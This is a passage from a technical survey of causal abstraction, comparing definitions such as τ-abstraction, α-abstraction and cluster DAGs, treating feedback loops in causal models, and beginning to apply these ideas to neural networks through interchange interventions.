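g(y, v) = τ_Y(F_i(x, u)) for any x and u with τ(x) = y and τ_U(u) = v,

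where τ_Y computes Y from its group. In other words, one picks any low-level values that match the high-level inputs, computes the altered equations once, and translates the result. For a cold room we can try 18 degrees, which gives Light = 0. For a mild room, 20 degrees gives 1, and for a hot room, 22 degrees gives 0. These three results are the expected high-level equation. Trying 19, 21 and 23 instead would give the same results. If the rewired light went off at 21, however, 20 and 21 would give different results for a mild room, and the rewiring would have no high-level counterpart.

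The formula can turn a hard intervention into a soft one. In an example from Massidda and colleagues, a low-level model adds two bits and stores the sum as two further bits, which are worth 2 and 1. The high-level model has the equation Y3 = Y1 + Y2. If someone fixes the last bit of the sum at 1, the other bit is still 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the high-level equation becomes

Y3 = 2·Y1·Y2 + 1.

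The altered model computes 0 + 0 as 1 and 1 + 1 as 3. No hard intervention on Y3 could represent this change.

The stricter condition has a cost. Massidda and colleagues write that their definition coincides with τ-abstraction when all interventions are hard, but in fact it excludes some τ-abstractions. One of them is the gas grill model without Gas level. Take the context in which the gas is connected, the knob is at 3 and the igniter is down, together with a state in which the gas level is 1. Computed once from these values, the low-level equation gives a flame of 1, while the shortened model gives 3. The equations would never produce this state, and nobody is allowed to set the gas level, but the condition covers it anyway. (Geiger and colleagues later generalise soft interventions to interventionals, whose new equations may depend on the old ones.)

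### Agreeing on some questions but not others

All these definitions compare two models as a whole, whereas Xia and Bareinboim's *Neural Causal Abstractions* defines agreement on a particular query Q. Q can be any observational, interventional or counterfactual probability that concerns whole groups of low-level variables and has a high-level counterpart. In the paper's nutrition example, the high-level model replaces the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish with its calories. The probability that a dish contains 20 calories can be computed in the low-level model by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of grams that come to 20 calories. The probability that it contains 5 grams of carbohydrate has no high-level counterpart, so it can't serve as Q.

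H is Q-τ consistent with L if it gives the same probability as this sum. If that holds for every such query at one of the three layers, H is consistent with L at that layer.

A model can be consistent at the observational layer but not at the interventional one. Xia and Bareinboim describe a cancer drug that patients take in two doses. It helps only wealthy patients, who have better nutrition and medical care and are also more likely to take both doses. In the low-level model, 85% of the patients who take both doses recover, against 10% of the others. The high-level model merges the doses into one variable X, which is 1 if the patient takes both. If it leaves out wealth and X raises the chance of recovery from 10% to 85%, it reproduces all the observational data. But it predicts that 85% would recover if everyone took both doses, when the correct figure is 50%. Xia and Bareinboim also construct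 a high-level model that gives the correct figure, by keeping wealth as an exogenous variable that affects both X and recovery.

Another of their examples shows the gap between interventions and counterfactuals, although they use it to criticise exact transformation. Earthquakes and smoke each occur with probability 1/2. An alarm is meant to ring if either occurs, but half the time a fault reverses it, so that it rings only if neither does. The high-level variables are Disaster, which is 1 if there is an earthquake or smoke, and Alarm. In one high-level model, the two are unrelated, with Disaster equal to 1 with probability 3/4 and Alarm decided by a separate fair coin. This model is correct about every intervention on either variable, since the real alarm also rings half the time whether or not someone causes a disaster. But suppose there is an earthquake and the alarm rings. In the low-level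 model, the alarm would have stayed silent without a disaster, because there is no fault, whereas in the high-level model it would have rung anyway.

Xia and Bareinboim extend the earlier theorem about causal layers to abstraction. They show that for almost every low-level model with a fully consistent abstraction, some other high-level models match it at one layer but not at the layer above.

These layers correspond to the last column of the table, so every definition except exact transformation can detect the missing link between Disaster and Alarm. Xia and Bareinboim show that consistency at the counterfactual layer is practically the same as constructive abstraction. The remaining differences concern only the exogenous variables, such as contexts with probability zero.

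### Short lists and long lists

Removing an intervention from the low-level list never invalidates an exact transformation, a uniform transformation or a τ-abstraction, as long as the high-level list shrinks to match, but adding one can. A short list therefore makes abstractions easy to find, but they may provide little information about the system.

In the alarm model, if the only allowed intervention is ∅, the high-level model with the missing link is an exact transformation under many different maps τ. Under one of these maps, the variable called Alarm records whether there is smoke. All eight low-level states are equally likely, so any τ works if it maps three of them to each high-level state with a disaster and one to each high-level state without. There are 1,120 such maps, and most have no sensible interpretation.

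At the opposite extreme, the high-level model allows every hard intervention. Lorenz and Tull treat this as the standard case, reasoning that someone who could carry out all of these interventions could identify the entire causal model. But some high-level interventions may be meaningless. For example, Beckers and colleagues ask what it would mean to change the temperature in the ideal gas law while keeping pressure and volume constant.

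As in the averaging example, allowing many low-level interventions can rule out even a good abstraction. In the correct high-level version of the alarm model, a fault reverses the link between Disaster and Alarm half the time. ω_τ translates preventing all smoke into doing nothing, because there may still be an earthquake. Yet preventing smoke changes Disaster whenever there would have been smoke but no earthquake, so strong abstraction rejects the correct model.

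Like Geiger and colleagues, Xia and Bareinboim avoid this by allowing only low-level interventions that set whole groups. They exclude the other interventions that ω_τ can translate, calling them "contrived", but preventing smoke is hardly contrived. If the allowed interventions don't suit an application, they suggest choosing different groups. In the voting example, one could give the third voter a separate high-level variable, alongside a total for the other 32 members of the group. Forcing that person's vote would then have a high-level counterpart. Doing the same for all 99 voters would keep every individual vote and leave little abstraction.

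The reasons for leaving an intervention off the list should not depend on whether the two models agree about it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* illustrates a similar problem, which arises when people test a single model against the world. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not affect A. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes as well. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too. If an action counts as an intervention on B only when it leaves A alone, her prediction can't fail, even if B actually causes A. The paper proves that under this kind of interpretation, no experiment can refute a model that fits the observational data. Similarly, if an intervention could be dropped whenever the two models disagreed about it, no disagreement could show that one model fails to be an abstraction of the other.

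## How do definitions based on graphs relate to those based on functions?

Constructive abstraction starts with a map τ on whole states and requires τ to split across separate groups of variables. The α-abstraction starts with the groups. A third approach groups the nodes of the causal graph and does not use the equations. Under certain assumptions, these approaches lead to the same high-level graph.

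### Maps first, consistency later

Rischel (2020), in *The Category Theory of Causal Models*, introduced the α-abstraction from a low-level model L to a high-level model H. It consists of

- a set R of relevant variables in L (the map ignores the others);
- a surjective function a from R to the variables of H;
- for each high-level variable Y, a surjective function α_Y from the joint values of Y's group to the values of Y, where Y's group, a⁻¹(Y), contains the variables that a sends to Y.

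In the example with two causes and their sum, R contains all three low-level variables. The function a sends X1 and X2 to S, and Y to Y. α_S adds X1 and X2, and α_Y changes nothing. This is almost the same information as in Geiger and colleagues' alignment, except that α_Y can't be partial.

The definition of an α-abstraction doesn't involve the models' equations. The same maps still give an α-abstraction if the low-level equation is Y = 2·X1 + X2 and 3 is added to Y's possible values, although no high-level model with these variables can then predict the effect of S. In a more extreme example from the notebook *Abstraction Mapping*, X1 causes X2 in L, but X2 causes X1 in H. Identity maps still make H an α-abstraction of L if the variables have the same possible values. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) write in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* that any mapping is permissible as long as it is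 surjective.

Consistency is a separate test, which one applies query by query. For high-level variables X and Y (or sets of them), and every setting x of X's group, it requires

P_H(Y | do(X = α_X(x))) = α_Y(P_L(a⁻¹(Y) | do(a⁻¹(X) = x))),

where the right-hand side is a pushforward under α_Y. With Y = 2·X1 + X2, the query about the effect of Y on S passes, since there is no such effect in either model, but the query about the effect of S on Y fails. An α-abstraction is interventionally consistent if every query passes. (If some fail, the largest mismatch serves as a numerical error, which methods for learning α try to minimise.)

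*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) adds an intervention kernel, which gives each high-level intervention a probability distribution over the low-level ways to carry it out. This makes the test more lenient. In the binary cholesterol model, suppose do(TC = 1) means raising LDL half the time and HDL half the time. A high-level model that predicts a 50% risk of heart disease is then correct, even though neither raising LDL nor raising HDL produces that risk. The test above would reject this model because it checks each low-level setting separately.

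### Zennaro's classification

Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, classifies definitions by the properties they require of a map, leaving consistency aside. A map can have these properties on the structural layer, which concerns variables and arrows, or on the distributional layer, which concerns values and their probabilities. Three of the properties apply to both variables and values:

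| Required property | Forbidden for variables | Forbidden for values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality: everything in L has an image in H | Dropping a variable, such as tar deposits between smoking and cancer | Dropping a value, such as "non-smoker" |
| Surjectivity: everything in H comes from something in L | Adding a variable, such as an environmental cause of both smoking and cancer | Adding a level of smoking that L doesn't have |
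| Injectivity: different things in L have different images | Merging smoking and tar into one variable | Merging light and heavy smoking into one value |

Three further properties concern arrows:

- Functoriality forbids dropping or reversing a causal link.
- Fullness forbids adding a link, such as a direct effect of smoking on cancer when L has only the path through tar.
- Faithfulness forbids merging several links into one. (This is a different notion from the faithfulness of a probability distribution.)

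The α-abstraction requires surjectivity for both variables and values, but functionality only for values. It can therefore leave out the tar variable, but not the value for non-smokers. Because it places no requirements on the arrows, it permits the reversed model. Among the definitions in Zennaro's review, only a category-theoretic one by Otsuka and Saigo requires functoriality. None requires injectivity, since that would forbid merging.

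Zennaro doesn't recommend a particular set of properties, and even surjectivity is optional for some purposes. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, Schooltink and Zennaro don't require surjectivity on variables, so that several detailed models can each describe part of one coarse model. For example, one study might cover hunting, deer and squirrels, while another covers wolves, eagles and two species of deer.

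The classification also separates two meanings of "coarser": having fewer variables and having less precise ones. These correspond to Geiger and colleagues' variable merge and value merge. Definitions based only on τ, such as exact transformation, include no explicit conditions on variables or arrows. But Zennaro points out that consistency still restricts the high-level graph indirectly, which raises the question of how far consistency determines that graph.

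### Grouping the nodes of a graph

Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs*, start from the graph because researchers often don't know enough to write down equations, or even a complete graph. A DAG is a directed acyclic graph. Theirs also contain two-headed arrows, X ↔ Y, for variables that share an unobserved cause. To form a cluster DAG, one divides all the variables into clusters and draws

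- C → D if some variable in C is a parent of some variable in D;
- C ↔ D if some variable in C shares an unobserved cause with some variable in D.

The result must have no cycles. Links within a cluster disappear, so many detailed graphs are compatible with the same cluster DAG.

If there is no arrow from cluster C to cluster D, no variable in C directly affects any variable in D. An arrow from C to D is less informative because, as *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) explains, it rules out links from D to C, but any given pair of variables from C and D may still have no link.

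Anand and colleagues prove that the usual graphical rules for causal inference remain valid for whole clusters. If the cluster DAG implies that two clusters are independent given a third, so does every compatible graph. If an effect is identifiable from the cluster DAG, meaning that one can compute it from the graph and observational data alone, the resulting formula is correct in every compatible graph. They also prove that for any low-level SCM compatible with the cluster DAG, there is an SCM over the clusters that has the cluster DAG as its graph and yields the same answers to all counterfactual questions about whole clusters.

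But the value of a cluster in that SCM is the full list of its members' values. The graph doesn't determine whether a shorter summary is adequate. The equations Y = X1 + X2 and Y = 2·X1 + X2 both give the cluster DAG {X1, X2} → {Y}, but the sum X1 + X2 is an adequate summary only for the first.

### Four variables, grouped in two ways

Suppose smoking leaves tar in the lungs, tar causes cancer, and cancer causes weight loss. Stress, which nobody has measured, makes people both smoke more and lose weight. A researcher could group the four measured variables by role, into Exposure (smoking and tar) and Illness (cancer and weight loss). The researcher could instead group them by data source, into Questionnaire (smoking and weight loss) and Examination (tar and cancer).

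| Link in the detailed graph | Grouped by role | Grouped by source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking → Tar | inside Exposure | Questionnaire → Examination |
| Tar → Cancer | Exposure → Illness | inside Examination |
| Cancer → Weight loss | inside Illness | Examination → Questionnaire |
| Smoking ↔ Weight loss | Exposure ↔ Illness | inside Questionnaire |

Grouping by source creates a cycle, although the detailed graph has none. Anand and colleagues call such a grouping inadmissible, and their results don't cover it. (Yvernes (2025), in *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs*, extends the graphical rules to groupings with cycles.)

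Grouping by role gives a valid cluster DAG, but it still has a cost. In the detailed graph, the effect of setting smoking to s and tar to t is identifiable. With c for cancer and w for weight loss, it is

P(c, w | do(s, t)) = P(c | t) · Σ_s′ P(w | c, s′)·P(s′).

The first factor works because no unobserved cause links tar to cancer. The sum averages over people's smoking habits to remove the influence of stress. But the effect of Exposure on Illness is not identifiable in the cluster DAG, because the same cluster DAG would result if an unobserved factor affected both tar and cancer, and then P(c | t) would no longer measure the effect of tar.

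Anand and colleagues give a similar example with four variables, and a medical example in which identifiability depends on the choice of clusters. Before clustering, the medical graph contains a blood pressure drug, stroke, age, blood pressure, other illnesses, medication history and sleep quality. The effect of the drug on stroke is identifiable if sleep quality stays separate and the other four background variables form one cluster. It is not identifiable if one cluster contains sleep quality and blood pressure, and another contains age and other illnesses. Moving medication history into the second cluster creates a cycle. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026) looks for clusterings that never lose identifiability, and confirms that avoiding cycles is not enough to guarantee this.

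### When consistency determines the graph

Schooltink and Zennaro (2024) connect the two approaches in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*. They prove that if an α-abstraction is interventionally consistent, every low-level variable is relevant, and every α_Y is bijective (so it merges no values), then the graph of H is the cluster DAG formed by grouping L's variables according to a. They assume acyclic models and faithfulness, which here means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it.

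The proof shows that each link in the graph leaves a trace in the distributions:

- Because the value maps are bijective, two interventional distributions over whole groups are equal in L exactly when their counterparts are equal in H.
- If X directly affects Y, no intervention on the other variables can block the effect. If X has no direct effect, some intervention does block it. The two models must therefore have the same arrows between groups.
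- If X directly affects Y, and interventions block every other route between them, then observing X and setting X have the same consequences for Y unless the two share an unobserved cause. If X and Y have no direct link, an unobserved cause shows up as a correlation that no intervention on other variables removes.

Conversely, every cluster DAG is the graph of some consistent α-abstraction of this kind. To construct it, one bundles the equations in each cluster. In the smoking example, let f_C and f_W be the equations for cancer and weight loss, with their own inputs U_C and U_W. Then

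Illness = (f_C(Tar, U_C), f_W(f_C(Tar, U_C), Stress, U_W)).

The equation for weight loss originally used cancer, but both are now part of the variable Illness. Substituting the equation for cancer into the one for weight loss avoids making Illness its own parent.

Xia and Bareinboim's alarm model, in which a fault reverses the alarm half the time, shows why the theorem needs faithfulness. If we combine earthquake and smoke into one variable without merging any values, the cluster DAG has an arrow from this variable to the alarm. But a high-level model without the arrow is also consistent, because the alarm rings half the time whatever the variable's value.

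Another example from Schooltink and Zennaro shows that merging values can make an arrow in the cluster DAG unnecessary. Let Y = X·Z, where X is 1 or 2 and Z is any odd number. The high-level model keeps X and Z but records only whether Y is odd. Since Z is always odd, Y is odd exactly when X is 1. The abstraction is consistent, and Z no longer affects the high-level Y, but the cluster DAG still has an arrow from Z to Y. According to Schooltink and Zennaro, merging values can't make new arrows necessary.

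The theorem requires bijective value maps, which never merge values. This limits it considerably, because an abstraction of an acyclic model can fail only when it merges values. The cluster DAG doesn't help determine which values can be merged.

### Leaving variables out of the graph

A cluster DAG has to put every variable in some cluster, which is awkward when a variable is only an intermediate step. In Schooltink and Zennaro's example, smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits, which nobody can measure, and the tar causes lung cancer and shortness of breath. Clustering tar with either cause makes it impossible to intervene on the two causes independently, while clustering it with either effect makes that effect appear to cause the other.

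They therefore define partial cluster DAGs, which may leave variables out. The rules for drawing links change as follows:

- C → D if a directed path leads from a variable in C to one in D and passes only through omitted variables.
- C ↔ D if an unobserved cause reaches both clusters directly or through omitted variables.
- C ↔ D also if an omitted variable affects both clusters, directly or through other omitted variables.

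Leaving out tar gives arrows from smoking and air quality to both cancer and shortness of breath. It also gives a two-headed arrow between cancer and shortness of breath, because tar is now an unobserved common cause. Without that arrow, the graph would wrongly imply that the two symptoms are independent once we know a person's smoking and air quality.

With this change, the theorem no longer requires every variable to be relevant. The graph of any consistent α-abstraction with bijective value maps is a partial cluster DAG, and every partial cluster DAG is the graph of such an abstraction.

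### The link to constructive abstraction

Schooltink and Zennaro also state that α-abstractions are equivalent to constructive τ-abstractions if every combination of low-level values occurs in some context. The two definitions use the same kind of maps. Combining the functions α_Y gives a τ that computes each high-level variable from its own group of low-level variables, and the variables outside R form the group that constructive abstraction discards.

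However, a constructive abstraction must match L in every context, whereas even a consistent α-abstraction only has to match L's distributions. Schooltink and Zennaro acknowledge that constructive abstraction is stricter about exogenous variables, but this difference alone breaks the equivalence.

For example, suppose that the fault in the alarm model occurs only a quarter of the time. The alarm then rings with probability 3/4 if there is a disaster and 1/4 if there isn't. Now take a high-level model with three kinds of context. In a quarter of contexts the alarm always rings, in another quarter it never rings, and in the remaining half it rings exactly when there is a disaster. This model gives the same two probabilities, so the α-abstraction is consistent. Faithfulness also holds, and every combination of low-level values occurs in some context.

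But the faulty alarm in the low-level model rings only when there is no disaster. The high-level model has no context in which the alarm behaves this way, so it can't be a constructive abstraction.

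## Can models with feedback loops be abstracted?

Most of the models so far have been acyclic, but many real systems contain feedback. For example, the price of a product depends on the quantities that people supply and demand, and those quantities depend on the price. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) points out that the underlying process in such systems is acyclic over time. Loops appear when a model approximates the process or describes only its equilibrium. Many loops therefore result from abstraction, so a definition of abstraction has to handle them.

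### No solution, or more than one

In a cyclic model, one can't compute the variables one after another, so one has to look for values that satisfy all the equations at once. Suppose X is a number and Y is true or false:

- X = 6 if Y is true, and 0 otherwise
- Y is true if X ≤ 5, and false otherwise

Suppose a model has a feedback loop in which X is 6 when Y is true and 0 when Y is false, while Y is false when X is 6 and true when X is 0. No values of X and Y satisfy both equations, so the model has no solution. If we change the equation for Y so that Y is true exactly when X > 5, the model has two solutions: X = 6 with Y true, and X = 0 with Y false. The equations don't determine which one occurs, so a distribution over contexts doesn't determine a distribution over states, as it would in a model without feedback loops.

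An intervention can remove the problem. After do(Y = true), X = 6 is the only possibility in both models. But an intervention can also create the problem, as in this simplified version of an example from Bongers and colleagues:

- A = B + C
- B = −C
- C = A + 1

The only solution is A = 0, B = −1, C = 1. After do(B = 1), the other two equations imply that A = A + 2, which is impossible. After do(B = −1), they only require that C = A + 1, so there are infinitely many solutions, even though B already equaled −1. In a finite acyclic model, setting a variable to the value it already has never changes the solution.

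### Merging variables can create a loop

Beckers and colleagues give an example in which the low-level model is a simple chain of binary variables, X1 → X2 → X3, with X1 = U, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2. The high-level model merges the two ends of the chain into Y1 = (X1, X3) and keeps the middle as Y2 = X2. In the context U = 0, the low-level model gives these results:

| Low-level intervention | Y1 | Y2 |
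| --- | --- | --- |
| do(X1 = 1, X3 = 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| do(X1 = 0, X3 = 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| do(X2 = 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| do(X2 = 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The top two rows show that Y2 depends on Y1, and the bottom two show that Y1 depends on Y2. No acyclic high-level model can match both. Beckers and colleagues consider only acyclic models, so they conclude that the chain has no exact abstraction with these variables. But a cyclic model does match:

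- Y1 = (U, Y2)
- Y2 = the first component of Y1

Despite the loop, this model has exactly one solution in each context, with or without a hard intervention, because Y2 uses only the first component of Y1, which doesn't depend on Y2.

The same is true whenever one bundles the variables of a finite acyclic model without merging any values. The bundled equations have the same solutions as the originals, and an intervention on whole bundles leaves the original model acyclic. The loop between Questionnaire and Examination in the smoking example therefore causes no problem for solving the equations either.

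### Processes that settle down

Rubenstein and colleagues prove a theorem about loops that arise when a model replaces a process by its equilibrium. Their low-level model describes n quantities at every time step t:

x(t + 1) = A·x(t) + E,

where A is a matrix of coefficients and E is a list of random inputs that stay the same at every step. This model is acyclic because each step depends only on the one before. The allowed interventions hold some of the quantities at fixed values for all time, and τ maps each trajectory to its limit.

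The theorem requires A to be a contraction, which means that for some number c below 1, applying A to any two states reduces the distance between them to at most c times what it was. In the limit, x = A·x + E. Solving each row for its own variable gives the high-level equations

Yᵢ = (Σⱼ≠ᵢ AᵢⱼYⱼ + Fᵢ) / (1 − Aᵢᵢ),

where F is distributed like E. The theorem states that this model, which may be cyclic, is an exact transformation of the process. The map ω turns "hold quantity j at y for all time" into do(Yⱼ = y).

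The main step of the proof shows that the process still converges to a single point after an intervention, because any two states agree on the quantities it holds fixed after one step, and their distance in the other quantities shrinks as before. This point satisfies the high-level equations as modified by the corresponding intervention.

For example, take

- x1(t + 1) = 0.5·x2(t) + 1
- x2(t + 1) = 0.5·x1(t)

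Starting from (0, 0), the process moves through (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (1.25, 0.5) and (1.25, 0.625) and approaches (4/3, 2/3). The high-level equations are x1 = 0.5·x2 + 1 and x2 = 0.5·x1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.75·x1 = 1, so x1 = 4/3 and x2 = 2/3.

Under do(x1 = 2), x2 becomes 1 in both models. The loop doesn't affect this result because, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains, an intervention on a variable removes that variable's equation, which breaks the loop. But if the constant in the equation for x1 rises from 1 to 2, x1 rises by 4/3 rather than 1, because part of the increase comes back through x2.

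The theorem also suggests that we can interpret a cyclic model as the equilibrium of an acyclic process that settles quickly compared with changes in its environment. The variables in the cyclic model can't all be read as coming after their parents in time.

The statement of the theorem has a small flaw. Time runs over all the integers, so the process has no first step, and many trajectories satisfy the equations. In the example, adding 2⁻ᵗ to both equilibrium values at every time t gives another solution. The low-level model therefore violates Rubenstein and colleagues' requirement that the solution be unique. The flaw does little harm, since all the trajectories have the same limit, and starting the process from a given state at a given time removes the problem.

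The contraction condition matters more, because a process can settle down by itself and still fail to settle after an intervention. The bathtub with an open drain is an example. In discrete time, one could write

- Depth(t + 1) = Depth(t) + Inflow − Outflow(t)
- Outflow(t + 1) = 0.2·Depth(t)

Without intervention, the outflow approaches the inflow, and the depth approaches five times the inflow. But if someone holds the outflow below the inflow, the depth keeps rising and there is no equilibrium. The formula for the high-level equations also fails, because the coefficient of Depth in its own equation is 1, which makes the formula divide by zero.

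At equilibrium, the equation for Depth reduces to "inflow equals outflow", which doesn't include depth. An SCM must have an equation for each variable, so this condition can't serve as the equation for depth. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) proposes a more flexible kind of model for systems with feedback.

### One solution or a set of solutions

Rubenstein and colleagues avoid these problems by requiring a unique solution under every allowed intervention. Beckers and Halpern assume acyclic models only to simplify the exposition, and note that their definitions and results stay the same for models with unique solutions. Requiring unique solutions keeps every distribution well defined, and even permits the model with A, B and C as long as setting B alone is not allowed. But it excludes the two-state model and any other system that could settle in more than one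 way.

Geiger and colleagues instead compare whole sets of solutions. For every allowed intervention, τ must map L's set of solutions onto H's.

Suppose we remove X from the two-state model. Substituting X's equation into the one for Y leaves Y = Y, which both values of Y satisfy. These are also the values of Y in the two original solutions, so the sets match. They also match after do(Y = true) and do(Y = false). However, the condition doesn't account for how often the system ends up in each state.

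Another weakness is that the condition holds trivially when both solution sets are empty. If the only allowed intervention is ∅, any unsolvable model is an exact transformation of the contradictory model under any surjective τ, even if the two models are unrelated. Allowing more interventions helps, since do(Y = true) gives the contradictory model a solution that the high-level model has to match. In a constructive abstraction of a model with finitely many variables, the allowed interventions include some that set every high-level variable. The high-level model always has a solution after these, so the solution sets can't all be empty.

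The choice between the two approaches matters only if the low-level model L has several solutions or none. If L has exactly one solution after an intervention, τ maps it to a single high-level state, so a matching H must also have exactly one. An exact abstraction of a finite acyclic model may contain loops, but it always has a unique solution under the allowed interventions.

### Sorting a list

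Geiger and colleagues also show how a loop can appear and then disappear as one simplifies a model with infinitely many variables. The model represents bubble sort, an algorithm that goes through a list from left to right and swaps neighbouring numbers if the left one is larger. It repeats this until the list is in order. The list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3 after one pass and 1, 2, 3 after two, and further passes don't change it.

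The low-level model has infinitely many rows and columns, so it can sort lists of any length. Row j contains the list after j − 1 passes, along with variables for the comparisons and for the number that the current pass is carrying to the right. To sort a list, one sets the first few variables in the top row. Unused variables have the value ⊥.

The simplification has three steps:

- Marginalisation removes the comparisons and the carried numbers, so that each row of the list depends directly on the row above. The new number at position i is min(xᵢ₊₁, max(x₁, …, xᵢ)), where ⊥ counts as larger than any number. (The formula printed in the paper is slightly different and would turn 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 1.)
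- The variable merge combines all the numbers at position i, from row 2 onwards, into one variable X*ᵢ. Its value is an infinite sequence. For the input 3, 2, 1, the sequences are X*₁ = (2, 1, 1, …), X*₂ = (1, 2, 2, …) and X*₃ = (3, 3, 3, …). The model is now cyclic, because later numbers at each position depend on earlier numbers at the others. It still has only one solution for each input, since one can work it out row by row.
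- The value merge replaces each sequence by the number at which it settles, which gives 1, 2 and 3. In the resulting model, each X*ᵢ depends only on the input, so the loops are gone. The model simply maps unsorted lists to sorted ones.

The final model is correct for every input list, but not for interventions on the sorted list. Suppose the input is 3, 2, 1 and an intervention sets X*₁ to (5, 5, 5, …), which holds the first position at 5 in every later row. The list then settles at 5, 5, 5. If the intervention sets X*₁ to (9, 5, 5, …) instead, the 9 moves to the right and the list settles at 5, 5, 9. Both interventions translate to do(X*₁ = 5), so no high-level equations can give the correct result for both.

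Geiger and colleagues' definition doesn't detect this failure if one compares the final model directly with the original, because their hard interventions can set only finitely many variables and X*₁ stands for infinitely many. But the value merge by itself is not a constructive abstraction, because each sequence in the cyclic model is a single variable that an intervention can set.

### Which loops are harmless?

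Bongers and colleagues provide a general theory of cyclic SCMs with finitely many variables, including a sufficient condition for leaving variables out. They call a model uniquely solvable with respect to a group of variables if, in almost every context and for every setting of the other variables, the equations for the group have exactly one solution. One can then remove the group by substituting this solution into the remaining equations. They prove that the smaller model matches the original on the remaining variables at all three causal layers.

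Without such a condition, removal may be impossible. Bongers and colleagues give the example

- x1 = x1 + x2 + x3
- x2 = x2
- x3 = 0

The equation for x1 can hold only if x2 + x3 = 0, so there is no solution after do(x2 = 1, x3 = 1). But a model that contains only x2 and x3 always has a solution when an intervention sets both, so no such model can agree with the original.

Bongers and colleagues call a model simple if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every group of its variables. Every acyclic model is simple, and a simple model stays simple after any hard intervention or removal of variables. The model with A, B and C is not simple, because fixing B leaves A and C with either no solution or infinitely many.

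Bundling the variables of a finite acyclic model can create loops, but the resulting model is always simple, because fixing some of the bundles leaves an acyclic model of the variables in the others. The equilibrium models in Rubenstein and colleagues' theorem are also simple, because a contraction is still a contraction when some quantities are held fixed.

Even in simple models, the rules used to read independences off an acyclic graph can fail, and Bongers and colleagues replace them with weaker ones. Saha writes in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) that the theory of cyclic models remains much less developed than that of acyclic ones. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) extends the theory to models that may have several solutions or none.

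Abstraction can also remove low-level loops, since a loop disappears from the high-level graph if all its variables are in the same group. *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (Madaleno, Pereira and Markham, 2026) uses this to learn an acyclic high-level graph from observational data. For cyclic linear models with non-Gaussian noise, such data can't identify a single low-level model, only a class of models that differ inside their feedback loops. The high-level graph is the same for the whole class, so the data do identify it. The paper's method learns this graph in time that grows at most with the cube of the problem's size, whereas existing methods for learning the whole class take exponential time.

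## How are the definitions applied to a neural network?

A trained neural network has the form of a deterministic SCM. Each neuron is a variable whose equation, in the simplest networks, applies an activation function such as ReLU to a weighted sum of other neurons' values. Training sets the weights, and the equations then stay fixed. Running the network on an input is a hard intervention on the input neurons.

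The variables can also be larger than single neurons. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) study BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They treat the network as a grid with one row for each of its 12 layers and one column for each token (a word or part of a word). Each cell is a variable whose value is a vector of activations and depends on every cell in the previous row.

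Networks are much easier to experiment on than the weather or an economy, which nobody can rerun with one factor changed. A researcher can read every activation in a network, set any of them to an exact value, and run the same input again with everything else unchanged. The network has no unobserved common causes, and answering a counterfactual question only takes another run.

### Taking over constructive abstraction

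Geiger and colleagues chose constructive abstraction in 2021 for two reasons. It matches each high-level variable with a group of low-level ones, which suits networks because they usually represent information in vectors. It also allows the high-level graph to have far fewer arrows than the network has connections.

Their first example is a small network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Ten input neurons represent each digit, with exactly one of them equal to 1. The rest of the network is

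- H1 = x + y
- H2 = z
- H3 = x + y
- Output = H1 + H2

The proposed algorithm computes S = x + y and W = z, then adds them. The alignment assigns H1 to S and H2 to W, and discards H3, which has no effect on the output.

The test uses interchange interventions, which run a model on one input (the base) while setting some variables to the values they have on another input (the source). For example, with the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), setting S to its source value of 9 changes the algorithm's answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. Setting H1 to its source value also changes the network's output to 12. If the alignment had assigned H3 to S instead, setting H3 to its source value would leave the output at 6, because the network doesn't use H3. Looking only at H3's values would not reveal this, since H3 always equals x + y, just as S does.

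Geiger and colleagues give two definitions of constructive abstraction in this paper. The first requires a match for every high-level intervention, as Beckers and Halpern do, while the second does not specify which interventions are allowed. They call the two equivalent, but their proofs establish only the second, because the proofs allow only interventions that fix all the inputs. The 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction* has only the definition based on alignments.

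### Comparing two pairs of shapes

The main example in the journal version is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a pentagon, a square or a triangle. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if exactly one pair matches. An obvious algorithm has the form of a tree:

- Y1 = True if X1 = X2, and False otherwise
- Y2 = True if X3 = X4, and False otherwise
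- Z = True if Y1 = Y2, and False otherwise

Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand to carry out this algorithm. The network represents each shape by two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. Four shapes therefore need eight input neurons.

The first hidden layer also has eight neurons. If the first pair of shapes has the codes (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the first four neurons are

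ReLU(a₁ − b₁), ReLU(a₂ − b₂), ReLU(b₁ − a₁), ReLU(b₂ − a₂).

Their sum, p, is |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|, which is zero exactly when the two shapes match. The other four neurons do the same for the second pair, and their sum is q. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and an output neuron combines them into

F = |p − q| − (1 − ε)·(p + q),

where ε is a small positive number. The network answers False if F is positive, and True otherwise. There are three cases:

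- If both pairs match, p and q are 0, so F is 0 and the answer is True.
- If only the second pair matches, q is 0 and F = εp, which is positive, so the answer is False. The same holds with the pairs reversed.
- If neither pair matches, F is ε·(p + q) minus twice the smaller of p and q. This is negative for small ε, so the answer is True.

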